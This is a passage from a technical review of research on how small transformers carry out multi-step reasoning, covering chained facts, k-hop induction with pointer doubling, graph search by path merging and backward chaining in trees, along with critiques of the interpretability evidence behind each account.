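### Where the remaining correct answers come from

Blind guessing would be right 8.3% of the time on the unfavourable orders, compared with the network's 20%. The network could make up most of the difference by ruling out wrong answers. By the end of the third layer, the rules always put the three tokens after A at the last position, along with the three before A if the chain goes back that far. None of these can be the answer to a four-step question. If the 12 facts form a single chain, every possible starting point is equally likely, and the network chooses at random among the second tokens it has not ruled out, it would be right about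 18% of the time on unfavourable orders.

A network that solved every favourable input would score 45% overall if it used elimination on the rest, and 39% if it guessed blindly. Both reported averages are therefore close to what the rules allow, given different assumptions about guessing.

Elimination remains a hypothesis. The two-layer models showed no sign of it. They scored 8.4% on two steps, but could have scored about 11% by ruling out the start and its neighbours. Elimination also requires the last position to receive a list of candidates, including tokens from facts it has no match with. The rules leave out this information, but a real transformer can pass it on because softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. An easy test would be to check the wrong answers, which should rarely be tokens within three steps of the start if the network uses elimination.

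Under the rules, a three-layer model cannot complete five reasoning steps, whatever the order of the facts. Yet the model scored 25.1% on five-step problems, about three times the guessing rate if each input contains 12 facts. Qin and colleagues take the drop from 46.1% to 25.1% as support for the rules and suggest that the model may have memorized its correct answers. But memorized facts cannot help, because none of the test facts occurred in training.

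A network using elimination would be expected to score about 19% on five-step problems with 12 facts and 28% with 10. The network could therefore have scored 25.1% without completing five steps, though this does not show that it used elimination. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence, because almost any account predicts that longer problems are harder.

A better test would be to group the five-step problems by order. On the same assumptions as before, the orders that raise four-step accuracy from 20% to 90% should raise five-step accuracy only from about 17% to 21%, because they let the last position rule out just one more token. A much larger gap would mean that the model does something the rules don't describe.

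### Removing one connection at a time

Qin and colleagues took an input that the model answered correctly and removed one attention link or residual connection at a time, restoring each before removing the next. They marked a connection as critical if removing it made the answer wrong. Together, the critical connections mapped the route that the information took to the answer.

For one four-step input, the critical connections followed the predicted route. The chain included the facts 67→79, 79→52 and 52→24, and 79→52 appeared last of the three in the input. Information from the other two facts came together at the position of 79→52, then moved to the end of the input.

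They also compared two inputs with the same chain in different orders. When 67→74 came after 59→67 and 74→42, the critical connections again formed the predicted route. When it did not, they became "chaotic and disorganized". Both inputs contain the same facts, so the symbols themselves cannot explain the difference. For a five-step input that the model answered correctly, the connections did not fit the rules.

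Qin and colleagues show maps for only four inputs: the first four-step example, the reordered pair and the five-step example. These are too few to tell how often the predicted route appears. We should also expect the disorder if the model guessed its answer. A guess may depend on small differences between scores, so many unrelated changes could overturn it.

Removing connections one at a time can also miss important ones, because if two routes carry the same token, removing either leaves the answer unchanged. Nor does it show what a connection carries. A researcher could test this by taking the example with A to E and replacing E with another token at the position for C→D, just before the third layer. If the rules describe the network, the answer should change to that token.

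### Depth and rival rules

The experiments provide little evidence about how the number of steps grows with depth, which is the main subject of the theory. They test the limits only for two and three layers, where the guaranteed number of steps is one and three, respectively. These values fit $2^{L-1}-1$, but they also fit the straight line $2L-3$. For four layers, the formulas give seven and five steps. The only four-layer model that Qin and colleagues report was trained on three steps, and Wang and colleagues traced a four-layer model on four steps, both too few to distinguish the formulas.

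The amount of computation needed may be one reason for the gap. If each additional step kept requiring five times as much data, seven steps would take 750 million problems, and the existing experiments already took up to three weeks on two A100 processors. The models have only one attention head per layer. Ordinary language models have several, which could let a position make different kinds of match in the same layer, so the results may not carry over to them.

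The experiments also don't compare the rules with close alternatives. In the earlier draft of the rules by Wang and colleagues, information could move between two positions if they held the same token, if they held information from the same place in the input, or if they held information from the two halves of a fact. Their four-layer model appeared to use more than one of these conditions, matching tokens in the first matching layer and the places that information had come from in later layers.

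The revised rules use odd-even pairing in the first layer and token matching in all later ones. Qin and colleagues prove that allowing all three kinds of match in every layer would not change what information about the tokens ahead of the start can reach the last position. This makes the theory simpler, but both sets of rules then give the same limits on accuracy. A network could stay within every limit in this section and still match by position where the revised rules specify token matching. Researchers have to look at the attention heads to find out which kind of matching it uses.

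### Heads that follow places and heads that follow tokens

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), an independent group in Chile, studied a related distinction in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. They trained a model on two tasks that have the same structure but require different kinds of look-up.

In the number task, the input is eight letters followed by numbers, each giving a distance to go back. If the last token is 2, the model must go back two places. If it finds a 1 there, it must go back one more, and so on until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols. From the pair AG, the model must find the earlier pair that starts with G, then repeat this with that pair's second letter until it reaches a pair that ends in a number. Both tasks take one to four steps.

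For each task, Urrutia and colleagues generated 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens and trained a 12-layer transformer based on the GPT-J architecture, with one head per layer and a hidden dimension of 128. The model uses rotary positional encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors to the input. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so an attention score depends on the query, the key and the distance between their positions.

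To classify a head, they swap the contents of two positions and look at where the attention goes. If it stays at the same place, the head is positional. If it follows the content, the head is symbolic. Write $v_{ij}(x)$ for the attention weights on positions $i$ and $j$, and $\pi$ for the swap. The two scores are

$$s_{\text{pos}}=\sum_{\pi}\alpha(\pi)\cos\big(v_{ij}(\pi x),\,v_{ij}(x)\big),\qquad s_{\text{sym}}=\sum_{\pi}\alpha(\pi)\cos\big(v_{ij}(\pi x),\,v_{ji}(x)\big),$$

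where cos is the cosine similarity and $\alpha(\pi)$ gives more weight to swaps between positions that receive very different amounts of attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two positions. If the weights stay in place after the swap, the positional score for that swap is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.22. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 on both, which is why both scores start high in an untrained model. Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure when one score has become high and the other low.

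In both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum only once pure heads, either positional or symbolic, had appeared. In the number task, positional heads fetched the letter and symbolic heads preserved it through the remaining layers. Because each layer had one head, the two kinds of look-up took place in different layers. The letter task used only symbolic heads.

The model learned the number task one step at a time, while new positional heads emerged. It learned all four lengths of the letter task almost together, when a symbolic head formed in the final layer, which every answer has to pass through.

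The number-task model also shows that a network can work one step at a time at positions other than the last. In a traced example, the first layer copied the answer letter to the number that pointed to it. Later layers passed the letter along the path until it reached the end of the input. In two of those layers, the last position already attended to the right position but received nothing useful, because the letter had not yet reached the position it attended to.

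The division of labour resembles the revised propagation rules, in which the first layer pairs tokens by place and later layers match them by content. But the study does not test those rules. In the letter task, a fact is a single token, so no pairing is needed. Every step leads backwards through the input, so the causal mask never blocks one. The model has 12 layers for at most four steps, so there is little need to combine facts in parallel. Urrutia and colleagues mention that models sometimes learned shortcuts that take more than one step per layer, but leave these for future work.

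The scores also cannot be applied unchanged to the models of Qin and colleagues. A swap is formally defined as exchanging the vectors that enter the attention layer. In models that add position vectors to the input, the swapped vectors carry their position information with them, so every head would count as symbolic, even one that does odd-even pairing. Researchers would have to swap the tokens before adding the position vectors.

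### Longer inputs

Positional and symbolic look-up also respond differently to long inputs. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the test inputs by adding irrelevant tokens at the start, without changing the path to the answer. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. On the number task, the model hardly generalized to longer inputs.

They explain the difference with hand-built attention layers that use a single rotation angle $\theta$. The measure is the gap between the highest attention score and the second highest, which they call the discrepancy. If the gap is zero, the head cannot pick out the right position. For an input of length $n$, they prove that

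$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n)\le\min\Big\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Big\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n)\le 1-\cos(\omega-n\theta),$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the number of letters. The gap for the number task shrinks because the rotation eventually brings some other position almost into line with the correct one. A symbolic head can avoid this by using a very slow rotation, so that distance hardly affects its scores. With eight letters and the angles that Urrutia and colleagues took from the second layers of their trained models, the limits at 100 tokens are 0.002 for the number task and 0.13 for the letter task.

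The theory predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but the hand-built letter layer is not an exact model of the trained network. With the same angle of 0.0027, the layer's limit falls to zero at about 291 tokens, yet the trained network was still over 90% accurate at 850. That angle is an average over many rotations, and the network may rely mainly on slower ones. The evidence for what the heads do in the trained models comes from timing, attention patterns and the arrangement of queries and keys, so it is less direct than the evidence Qin and colleagues obtained by removing links.

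Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. At 32 tokens, all three scored below 50% on the number task and above 88% on the letter task. At 100 tokens, they scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These results fit the theory, but the tests measured only accuracy. Language models may be bad at counting back a long way for other reasons, and a one-step task cannot show how they combine several facts.

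## Doubling the distance at each layer: k-hop induction and graph search

Qin and colleagues trained models with too few layers to show whether the number of reasoning steps grows exponentially with depth. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had already tested this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), using models with up to six layers and a task called k-hop induction.

One hop is the step that an induction head takes, from a token back to its previous occurrence and then to the token after that. The k-hop task repeats this step k times, each time starting from the position just reached. In the string D E C D B C A B A, the final A previously occurred at position 7, and the token after that is B, at position 8. This B previously occurred at position 5, and the token after that is C, at position 6. The C leads in the same way to the D at position 4, and the D leads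 to the E at position 2. Four hops therefore give E, and a fifth has no answer because there is no earlier E.

The same string could represent the facts D→E, C→D, B→C and A→B, with A as the query token. But k-hop induction differs from the jumbled-facts task in two ways. Every hop goes backwards, so the facts on the path always appear in reverse order and the causal mask never blocks attention to the next one. Tokens also recur with different successors, so the next hop depends on a token's position as well as its identity.

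### Pointer doubling

A model that took one hop per layer would need about k layers. Sanford and colleagues use a faster method called pointer doubling, in which every position works out its own hops at the same time. Suppose each position stores the number of the position h hops away. In one more layer, the last position can attend to the position whose number it stores, copy the number stored there, and so obtain the position 2h hops away.

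In their construction, layer 1 copies the preceding token into each position. In layer 2, each position attends to the most recent position whose copied token matches its own token, as in an induction head, and stores that position's number and token. Each later layer follows the stored number and copies the number and token it finds. For the example, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
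|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | D | E | C | D | B | C | A | B | A |
| One hop away (layer 2) | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Two hops away (layer 3) | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Four hops away (layer 4) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

In layer 4, position 9 attends to position 6, which stores the number 2 and the token E.

From layer 3 on, the construction matches places instead of tokens. Each position number becomes a point on a circle, so that the query for a stored number $a$ and the key for position $j$ have the dot product

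$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-j)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the input length. The score is 1 for the right position and at most $\cos(2\pi/N)$ for any other. With 100 tokens, the gap is only 0.002, so the layer has to multiply its scores by a large number before softmax can pick out one position. This differs from the revised propagation rules but resembles the four-layer model traced in the work on the buffer mechanism.

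### How many hops for how many layers

The theorem by Sanford and colleagues says that one head per layer and

$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. For one hop, this gives two layers. Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, found the same minimum for a similar task. They proved that one attention layer cannot look up the answer to a question in a list of question-answer pairs, while two layers can.

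Solving the formula for k shows that $L$ layers can handle values up to $2^{L-1}-1$, which is exactly the number of steps that the propagation rules guarantee.

However, the proof in the February 2024 version falls slightly short of this number. After layer 2, each position stores only where one hop leads, so a single look-up in layer 3 gives two hops, not the three given by the formula. The proof builds up k from its binary digits, and at each digit it adds only half the hops it should. The doubling it describes reaches $2^{L-2}$ hops, and some values of k need one more layer than the formula allows. This doesn't affect the conclusion that depth grows with the logarithm of k.

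A different first layer would recover the missing hops. Suppose that layer 1 attends directly to the previous occurrence of the same token and stores the number of the position after that occurrence, as in the positional induction head that Elhage and colleagues mention. After two, three and four layers, the last position could have the tokens one, three and seven hops away, which matches the formula. This works only if the head can skip its own position, which holds the same token.

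The two results make very different assumptions about width. In pointer doubling, each position stores only a few numbers and tokens, so its vector need not grow with k or the input length. Under the propagation rules, a position keeps every token it receives. The construction by Qin and colleagues gives each symbol in the vocabulary its own stretch of at least $2(n+1)(3^L+1)$ coordinates, where $n$ is the input length and $L$ is the number of layers. For three layers, 21 input tokens and 81 symbols, that comes to about 100,000 coordinates, roughly a hundred times as many as in their widest trained model. Sanford and colleagues need only short vectors, but they allow the computation at a single position to be any function, and that function may differ from one position to the next.

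The guarantees also cover different inputs. Pointer doubling relies on every hop leading backwards, while the number of steps guaranteed for the propagation rules holds for facts in any order.

### Why fewer layers should not be enough

Sanford and colleagues also argue that no construction can do much better. They use a model of parallel computing in which many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, a machine can perform any computation on the data in its own memory and exchange a limited amount of data with others. Under a well-known conjecture, such machines need a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ to tell one cycle of $n$ points from two separate cycles of $n/2$ points.

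Sanford and colleagues prove that the machines can imitate a transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. They then encode the cycle problem as a k-hop string in which every two hops move one edge along a cycle. After k hops, the path has covered k/2 edges, so it is back at its start if the k points form two cycles and halfway round if they form one. A transformer that solved k-hop induction in far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore give a faster method for the cycle problem than the conjecture allows.

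The result depends on the conjecture. It also requires that the vector length times the number of heads grow more slowly than k, that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, and that the input be at least about as long as k squared. The bound gives only a rate of growth, so it cannot be used to distinguish doubling from the tripling that the propagation rules allow for some fact orders. Both need a number of layers proportional to $\log k$.

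### What trained models learned

To see whether training finds such a solution, Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on strings of 100 tokens. The first token was k, from 0 to 16, and the rest came from an alphabet of four symbols, with no symbol appearing twice in a row. The main models had four heads per layer and vectors of length 128. Each training step used 32 new strings.

| Layers | Formula, $2^{L-1}-1$ | Doubling as in the proof, $2^{L-2}$ | Trained models do well up to |
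|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 16 | 16 (the most tested) |

Each extra layer doubled the number of hops the models could learn. A straight line cannot fit these figures, so they are much better evidence of exponential growth than results from two- and three-layer models alone. Sanford and colleagues place the threshold at $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, but the models learned only up to $2^{L-2}$ hops, the low end of the range that formula gives for $L$ layers. The three-layer model, for example, had an error of at most 1% on one and two hops, but its error rose rapidly beyond that.

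The exact match may be partly coincidence, because width also matters. Models with twice the vector length and twice as many heads did roughly as well as narrower models with one more layer. At both widths, the distance doubled with each added layer.

The attention patterns closely resemble the construction. For one 16-hop input, Sanford and colleagues picked out a head in each layer of the six-layer model. The head in layer 1 attended to the preceding token. The heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to the positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, where the construction would have 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The layer 5 head is not enough by itself, because its three hops plus the four already available make only seven, and layer 6 needs the result of eight. Another of the four heads in layer 5 presumably supplies the missing hop.

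Sanford and colleagues then compared every head with every number of hops, averaging over ten inputs. In the four-layer model, heads in layers 2 and 3 followed one hop and heads in layer 4 followed two, which is enough for four hops. On 16-hop problems, no head after layer 2 of the same model matched any number of hops well. Some heads also changed their behaviour with the task. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model followed one, three, five or seven hops depending on k.

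These comparisons show only correlation. The evidence for pointer doubling consists of the attention patterns and the sharp rise in errors at the predicted depths. Sanford and colleagues did not replace one stored position with another and check whether the answer changed to match.

Their experiments with less data suggest that doubling is not the only way transformers solve the task. With only 1,000 training strings, the models overfitted, but the six-layer model was still much better at three hops than the four-layer model. It had single-hop heads in layers 4, 5 and 6, which suggests that it took the three hops one after another. The same architecture can apparently learn serial or parallel reasoning on the same task, depending on how much data it gets.

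### Correct answers beyond the doubling range

The four-layer model still got 39% of the tokens right on 16-hop problems, compared with 25% for guessing among four symbols. Sanford and colleagues suggest two reasons. The vectors were longer than the input, so a position could store much of the preceding string and the feedforward network could do some of the computation. Also, with only four symbols, the previous occurrence of a token is rarely far back.

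Qin and colleagues suggest instead that some inputs have a favourable order, which lets positions collect more than doubling allows. This explanation fits their own task but not k-hop induction, because a favourable order requires a fact to come after both of its neighbours in the chain. On a k-hop path, the preceding fact always comes later in the input, where the causal mask hides it. Other copies of the same tokens may be in a better order, but they generally have different successors and so lead to the wrong place. The explanation by Sanford and colleagues is therefore more plausible, though neither group tested its own.

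### Why a solution can exist and still be hard to learn

A construction does not show that training can find the weights. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a task that combines facts in the input with facts the network has to store. In the paper's everyday example, a text contains the day of a football game and the fact that John is a quarterback, and the question is which day he plays. The answer requires knowing that a quarterback plays football, which isn't in the text.

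In the formal task, a permutation is a table that sends each of $N$ items to a different item. The input contains k permutations, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_k$, and a starting item $x$. Another k permutations, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$, stay the same throughout training and never appear in the input. The network must apply them all in alternation:

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x)$$

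When k is a power of two, a transformer with $\log_2 k+1$ layers can do this. Its first layer applies one hidden permutation and one from the input, and each later layer doubles the length covered by joining two stretches of equal length.

Learning the hidden permutations from full-length problems alone is hard. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove this for learners that can only measure averages over the data to a limited precision, a standard stand-in for gradient descent. Such a learner needs either a number of measurements that grows exponentially with k or a precision that would normally take exponentially many examples. A number of examples proportional to $kN\log N$ contains enough information to identify the permutations, but partial solutions are uncorrelated with the right answer, so a network that has learned only some of the permutations gets no signal that they are correct.

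Easier problems provide that sign. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent succeeds if it trains on problems of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, in that order. Each stage then needs about $k^4N^6$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number no longer grows exponentially with k. Mixing all these lengths from the start also works, because the layers still learn in order. Until a layer has learned where to attend, it spreads its attention evenly, and the next layer has nothing to learn from.

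These proofs assume that the copying matrices are fixed in advance. Each layer's result therefore already has its own buffer, and training only has to find where to attend and how to read out the answer. But the effect also appeared in an ordinary transformer with feedforward networks and learned embeddings. When trained on 100,000 problems that mixed one, two and four pairs of permutations, it learned to apply four pairs. It failed when every training problem had four pairs.

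The proof of difficulty does not apply directly to k-hop induction or to jumbled facts, since neither has hidden permutations, but it may help explain why Sanford and colleagues' experiments went so much further than Qin and colleagues'. Sanford and colleagues trained each model on 0 to 16 hops together and reached 16 hops on a laptop, while Qin and colleagues trained each model on a single number of steps and needed far more computing power. The tasks differ in other ways, but training Qin and colleagues' models on a mixture of lengths would be a simple test of this explanation. It might also make the four-layer models that the theory needs practical.

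Training on problems that are too hard can also keep a transformer from learning the right algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected when the graph's diameter, the longest of its shortest paths, is at most $3^L$. During training, graphs within this limit push the network towards the correct algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. When Ye, Fu and colleagues removed the graphs that were too large, both the simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm. A model that fails at long problems may therefore have enough capacity but have been trained on unsuitable data.

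### Merging paths in a graph

In the tasks so far, each token leads to only one next token, but a point in a graph can lead to several others, and most of the routes may be dead ends. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave transformers the one-way connections of a loop-free graph in random order, along with a start and a goal. The model had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal, which requires searching ahead before taking the first step. They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

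The main models had six layers with one attention head each, and no causal mask, so every position could receive information from the whole input. Saparov and colleagues trained them on 883 million graphs with up to 41 points. When they generated the graphs by a simple random method, most problems needed a lookahead of only one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches. They then generated graphs that gave equal numbers of problems at each lookahead up to 20 and made sure simple shortcuts would not work. A model trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on all the test sets.

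Saparov and colleagues propose that the model uses what they call path merging. Each point's position stores the set of points that can be reached from that point within some number of steps. In each layer, the position attends to a point at the edge of this set and adds that point's set to its own. In the path 1→2→3→4→5, for example, if the position for point 1 holds {1, 2, 3} and the position for point 3 holds {3, 4, 5}, one merge gives the position for point 1 the whole path. All positions do this at once, so the reach of the sets can double with every layer. The method also works in reverse, with each position storing the points that lead to its own point.

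To look for this algorithm in the trained models, Saparov and colleagues worked backwards from the answer:

1. They set each attention weight of the last position in the final layer to zero, and then to a large value. If either change lowered the score of the model's answer enough, they marked that attention link as important.
2. They repeated this in the earlier layers, looking for links that affected the answer or the important links in the final layer.
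3. For each important link, they replaced one point in the input with an unused one, or erased the information about one position, and checked whether the match between query and key changed. This showed which parts of the input the link depended on.
4. They followed this information forward from the first layer, keeping only links whose information could have arrived by then and that led to the answer.

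An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried each point on the path from start to goal into the last position. Across 2,000 test inputs, the method found path merging almost every time in the trained models, but not in an untrained model with random weights. The untrained model is a useful control because a flexible method of analysis might find merges in any network.

The study independently supports the general idea behind the propagation rules. It came out before them, from a different group, and used a different task and architecture. Its interventions cover thousands of inputs, whereas Qin and colleagues mapped four. It makes a strong case that many positions combine information in parallel and that their reach grows by merging.

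It provides much less evidence about the particular rules. Without a causal mask, the order of the facts cannot block a merge, so the study cannot test the predictions about order. Saparov and colleagues also counted two kinds of match as merges: one in which the two sets share a point, and one in which one set contains a point one step beyond the other. Only the first kind is the same-token matching in the revised rules.

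The models also merged less than the rules allow, since many merges did not use the largest sets available in their layer. This makes sense because six layers guarantee 31 steps by the formula $2^{L-1}-1$, and the training problems needed at most 20. Because of these smaller merges, however, a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. The propagation rules are better read as a limit on what a network can do than as a description of what it does in each layer.

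It is also unclear whether merging alone produces the answers. Saparov and colleagues discarded important links that were neither merges nor simple copies from points connected to the start or goal, and they accept that the model may use other methods at the same time. Running the model with only the links they kept would show how much of its accuracy comes from merging.

Some networks find paths without merging. According to *Spectral Journey* (2025), a transformer trained to find shortest paths learned to compare distances between vectors that represent the graph's connections. Its task was to write out a path, so the task may influence which method a network learns.

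### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Path merging needs few layers, but the models had more trouble learning it as the graphs grew. For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points, with 236 million examples per model. The proportion that learned the task fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. Making the models larger did not help. With graphs of up to 31 points, larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to the training they needed to solve the task. Models with a causal mask and rotary positional encoding had the same difficulty.

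Writing out the search in steps reduced the number of layers the model needed, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. In one version, the model was given the graph and the points visited so far, and had to predict the next step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total computation was higher. A second version split each step into choosing a visited point and then choosing where to go from it, with similar results.

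Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers trained in the standard way will not learn to search. This conclusion goes far beyond their evidence, which comes from small models trained from scratch on one kind of problem. They suggest that a curriculum might help, as it did for Wang, Nichani and colleagues. But Saparov's training data already mixed short and long searches in equal numbers, so including easy problems is not enough for large graphs.

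## Working backwards from the goal: path-finding in trees

In a tree, every point except the root has exactly one parent, so only one path runs from the root to any other point, whereas in a general graph several can. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used trees to analyse a trained network in unusual detail. They proposed that the network starts at the goal and works up towards the root, a method called backward chaining, and they tested much of this account with interventions.

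### Why the first move is the hardest

Each tree has 16 nodes, and a node can have up to two children. The input lists the 15 facts in random order, each giving an edge from a parent to one of its children, and ends with a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, one node per pass.

In a smaller tree with the facts C→F, C→E, B→D, A→C and A→B, the root is A and the goal is F, so the model should write C and then F. A has two children, and neither A→B nor A→C shows which of them leads to F. The network has to work that out in a single pass, before it has written any chain of thought that could help. Working backwards avoids the problem because F is the child in only one fact, C→F, and C is the child in only one fact, A→C.

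The model has six layers with one attention head each and a hidden dimension of 128. After training on 150,000 trees, it scored 99.7% on 15,000 new ones. Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as the share of paths that were entirely correct. But Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) reran the experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* and found that the published code scored each token separately, which is an easier test. Their own model got 99.9% of whole paths right, so a model can learn the task by the stricter standard too.

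### One parent per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues number the layers from 1. In layer 1, each child's position copies the parent from the position before it, much like odd-even pairing. The last position, which holds the root at first, copies the goal. The climb then goes as follows:

| Layer | Match made at the last position | Newly received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (it copies the goal) | F |
| 2 | F with the child in C→F | C |
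| 3 | C with the child in A→C | A |

The climb has reached A by way of C, so C is the next node to write.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this deduction heads. They reverse the lookup of an induction head, which finds a fact by its first token and receives the second. Layers 2 to 6 can each climb one step, so the model can climb at most five. The buffer mechanism's forward chain has the same limit of $L-1$ steps. If the climb reaches the root early, the remaining heads stop acting as deduction heads.

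The matching differs from that of the buffer mechanism in that it must link two different tokens for the same number. Brinkmann and colleagues gave each number one token for its role as a parent and another for its role as a child. When the last position receives C as a parent, it must next find C as a child, which has a different vector. A kernel close to the identity matrix would not do this. The network had to learn which tokens belong together, and it could learn each pair separately because there were only 16 numbers, all present in training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would work for unfamiliar symbols. Maltoni and Ferrara used one token per number and found the double tokens unnecessary.

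Linear probes support the account of layer 1. Brinkmann and colleagues trained each probe on 8,000 examples and scored it with F1, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| What the probe had to recover | Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nodes of a fact | child | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Both nodes of a fact | parent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
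| The goal | nodes on the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The parent's position never holds the whole fact because the causal mask hides the child from it.

### Causal scrubbing

To test the climb itself, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a method from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a report by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A researcher first states what each part of the network computes. This hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, because they should carry the same information, and that others don't matter. The researcher then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Setting an activation to zero is a cruder test because it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

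In the tree model, the head in layer $\ell$ should deliver the node $\ell-1$ steps above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of trees that have the same node at that height but differ elsewhere, and gave the head's output on one tree to the model while it worked on the other. They measured the result by the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right tokens a high probability:

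$$\text{performance preserved}=\frac{\text{loss after the swap}-\text{loss of uniform guessing}}{\text{normal loss}-\text{loss of uniform guessing}}$$

For paths of up to five steps, the swaps preserved close to 100% of performance. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two heads must do something else on these paths.

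This is good evidence that the heads carry the proposed information, but the percentage can stay high even when a swap makes the predictions much worse. The vocabulary has 35 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of about 3.56. If a swap raised a model's loss tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the formula would still give 97%. A head that the model ignored would also score highly, because swapping its output would change nothing. The model is unlikely to ignore all the heads involved in the climb, since information about parents can reach the last position only through attention. In the small example, replacing the C delivered in layer 2 with B would be a decisive test, because the answer should then change from C to B.

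Redwood Research also warns that passing the test does not prove a hypothesis. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can miss a component that works against the one under study.

Its own results show how demanding the full method can be when it makes many replacements at once. On a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial accounts preserved 88% and 84% of performance, but the account that combined them preserved only 72%. The simple account of induction heads preserved only 35% in a two-layer language model without feedforward networks, tested on text where induction was likely to help. To reach 86%, the researchers had to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and add further routes for information. The near-perfect figure for the tree model isn't directly comparable with these, because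 it comes from an artificial task and from testing the claim about each head separately.

### Longer paths: partial climbs in parallel

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 steps, and the last position can climb only five of them. Brinkmann and colleagues found that other positions, which they call register tokens, climb at the same time. Some of these positions hold commas, and others hold parent nodes that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere, so the network can use them as working memory without losing information.

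In layer 1, each register starts from a node determined mostly by the register's position in the input. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared as a parent. The goal comes later in the input, so it cannot affect the starting node. Each register then climbs one parent per layer, just as the last position does from the goal.

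The last position then combines these partial paths in the final two layers. This is a form of the merging that Saparov and colleagues later reported in general graphs. If the last position holds the path from G up through C to B, and a register holds the path from B up through E to A, the combined path is A→E→B→C→G.

Each climb is serial, but many climbs happen at once, and the model's reach jumps only when they are merged. This is less efficient than pointer doubling. After four layers, each climb in the tree model covers three steps. If the last position added another such climb in each of the last two layers, it would cover at most nine steps, and fewer if the climbs overlapped. By the formula for k-hop induction, five layers would be enough for 15 steps.

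Two experiments support this part of the account. In the first, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to recover the partial paths from the registers after layer 4, and it reached an F1 of 92.82%. They had used each register's attention pattern to work out which path it should hold, so the result confirms that the registers store the nodes they attend to, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

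In the second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the registers after layer 4 with those from another tree and measured how far the model's preference shifted away from the right answer. They tested only choices between two children, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little effect at five steps and a significant effect beyond that. Those are the distances at which the model has too few layers to finish climbing from the goal. But the registers did not account for the whole prediction at longer distances, which led the researchers to a third mechanism.

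### Looking one step ahead

The heads in layers 5 and 6 also help the model avoid dead ends. They attend to the child's position in every fact except those that start from the current node. Each of these facts raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. Nodes already on the path have their scores lowered too.

For example, suppose the facts are A→B, A→C, C→D and D→E, and the model is at A. The heads skip A→B and A→C. If all contributions are the same size, C→D adds 1 to C's score and subtracts 1 from D's, and D→E adds 1 to D's score and subtracts 1 from E's. C ends up with 1, B and D with 0, and E with −1. The model prefers C to B because C has a child.

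Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the path. If the goal is far away and one of the two children is a leaf, the other child must be on the path. One child is often a leaf when the path is long, because a long path leaves few nodes for side branches. A 13-step path, for example, uses 14 of the 16 nodes and leaves only two. The rule becomes a guess only when both children have children of their own.

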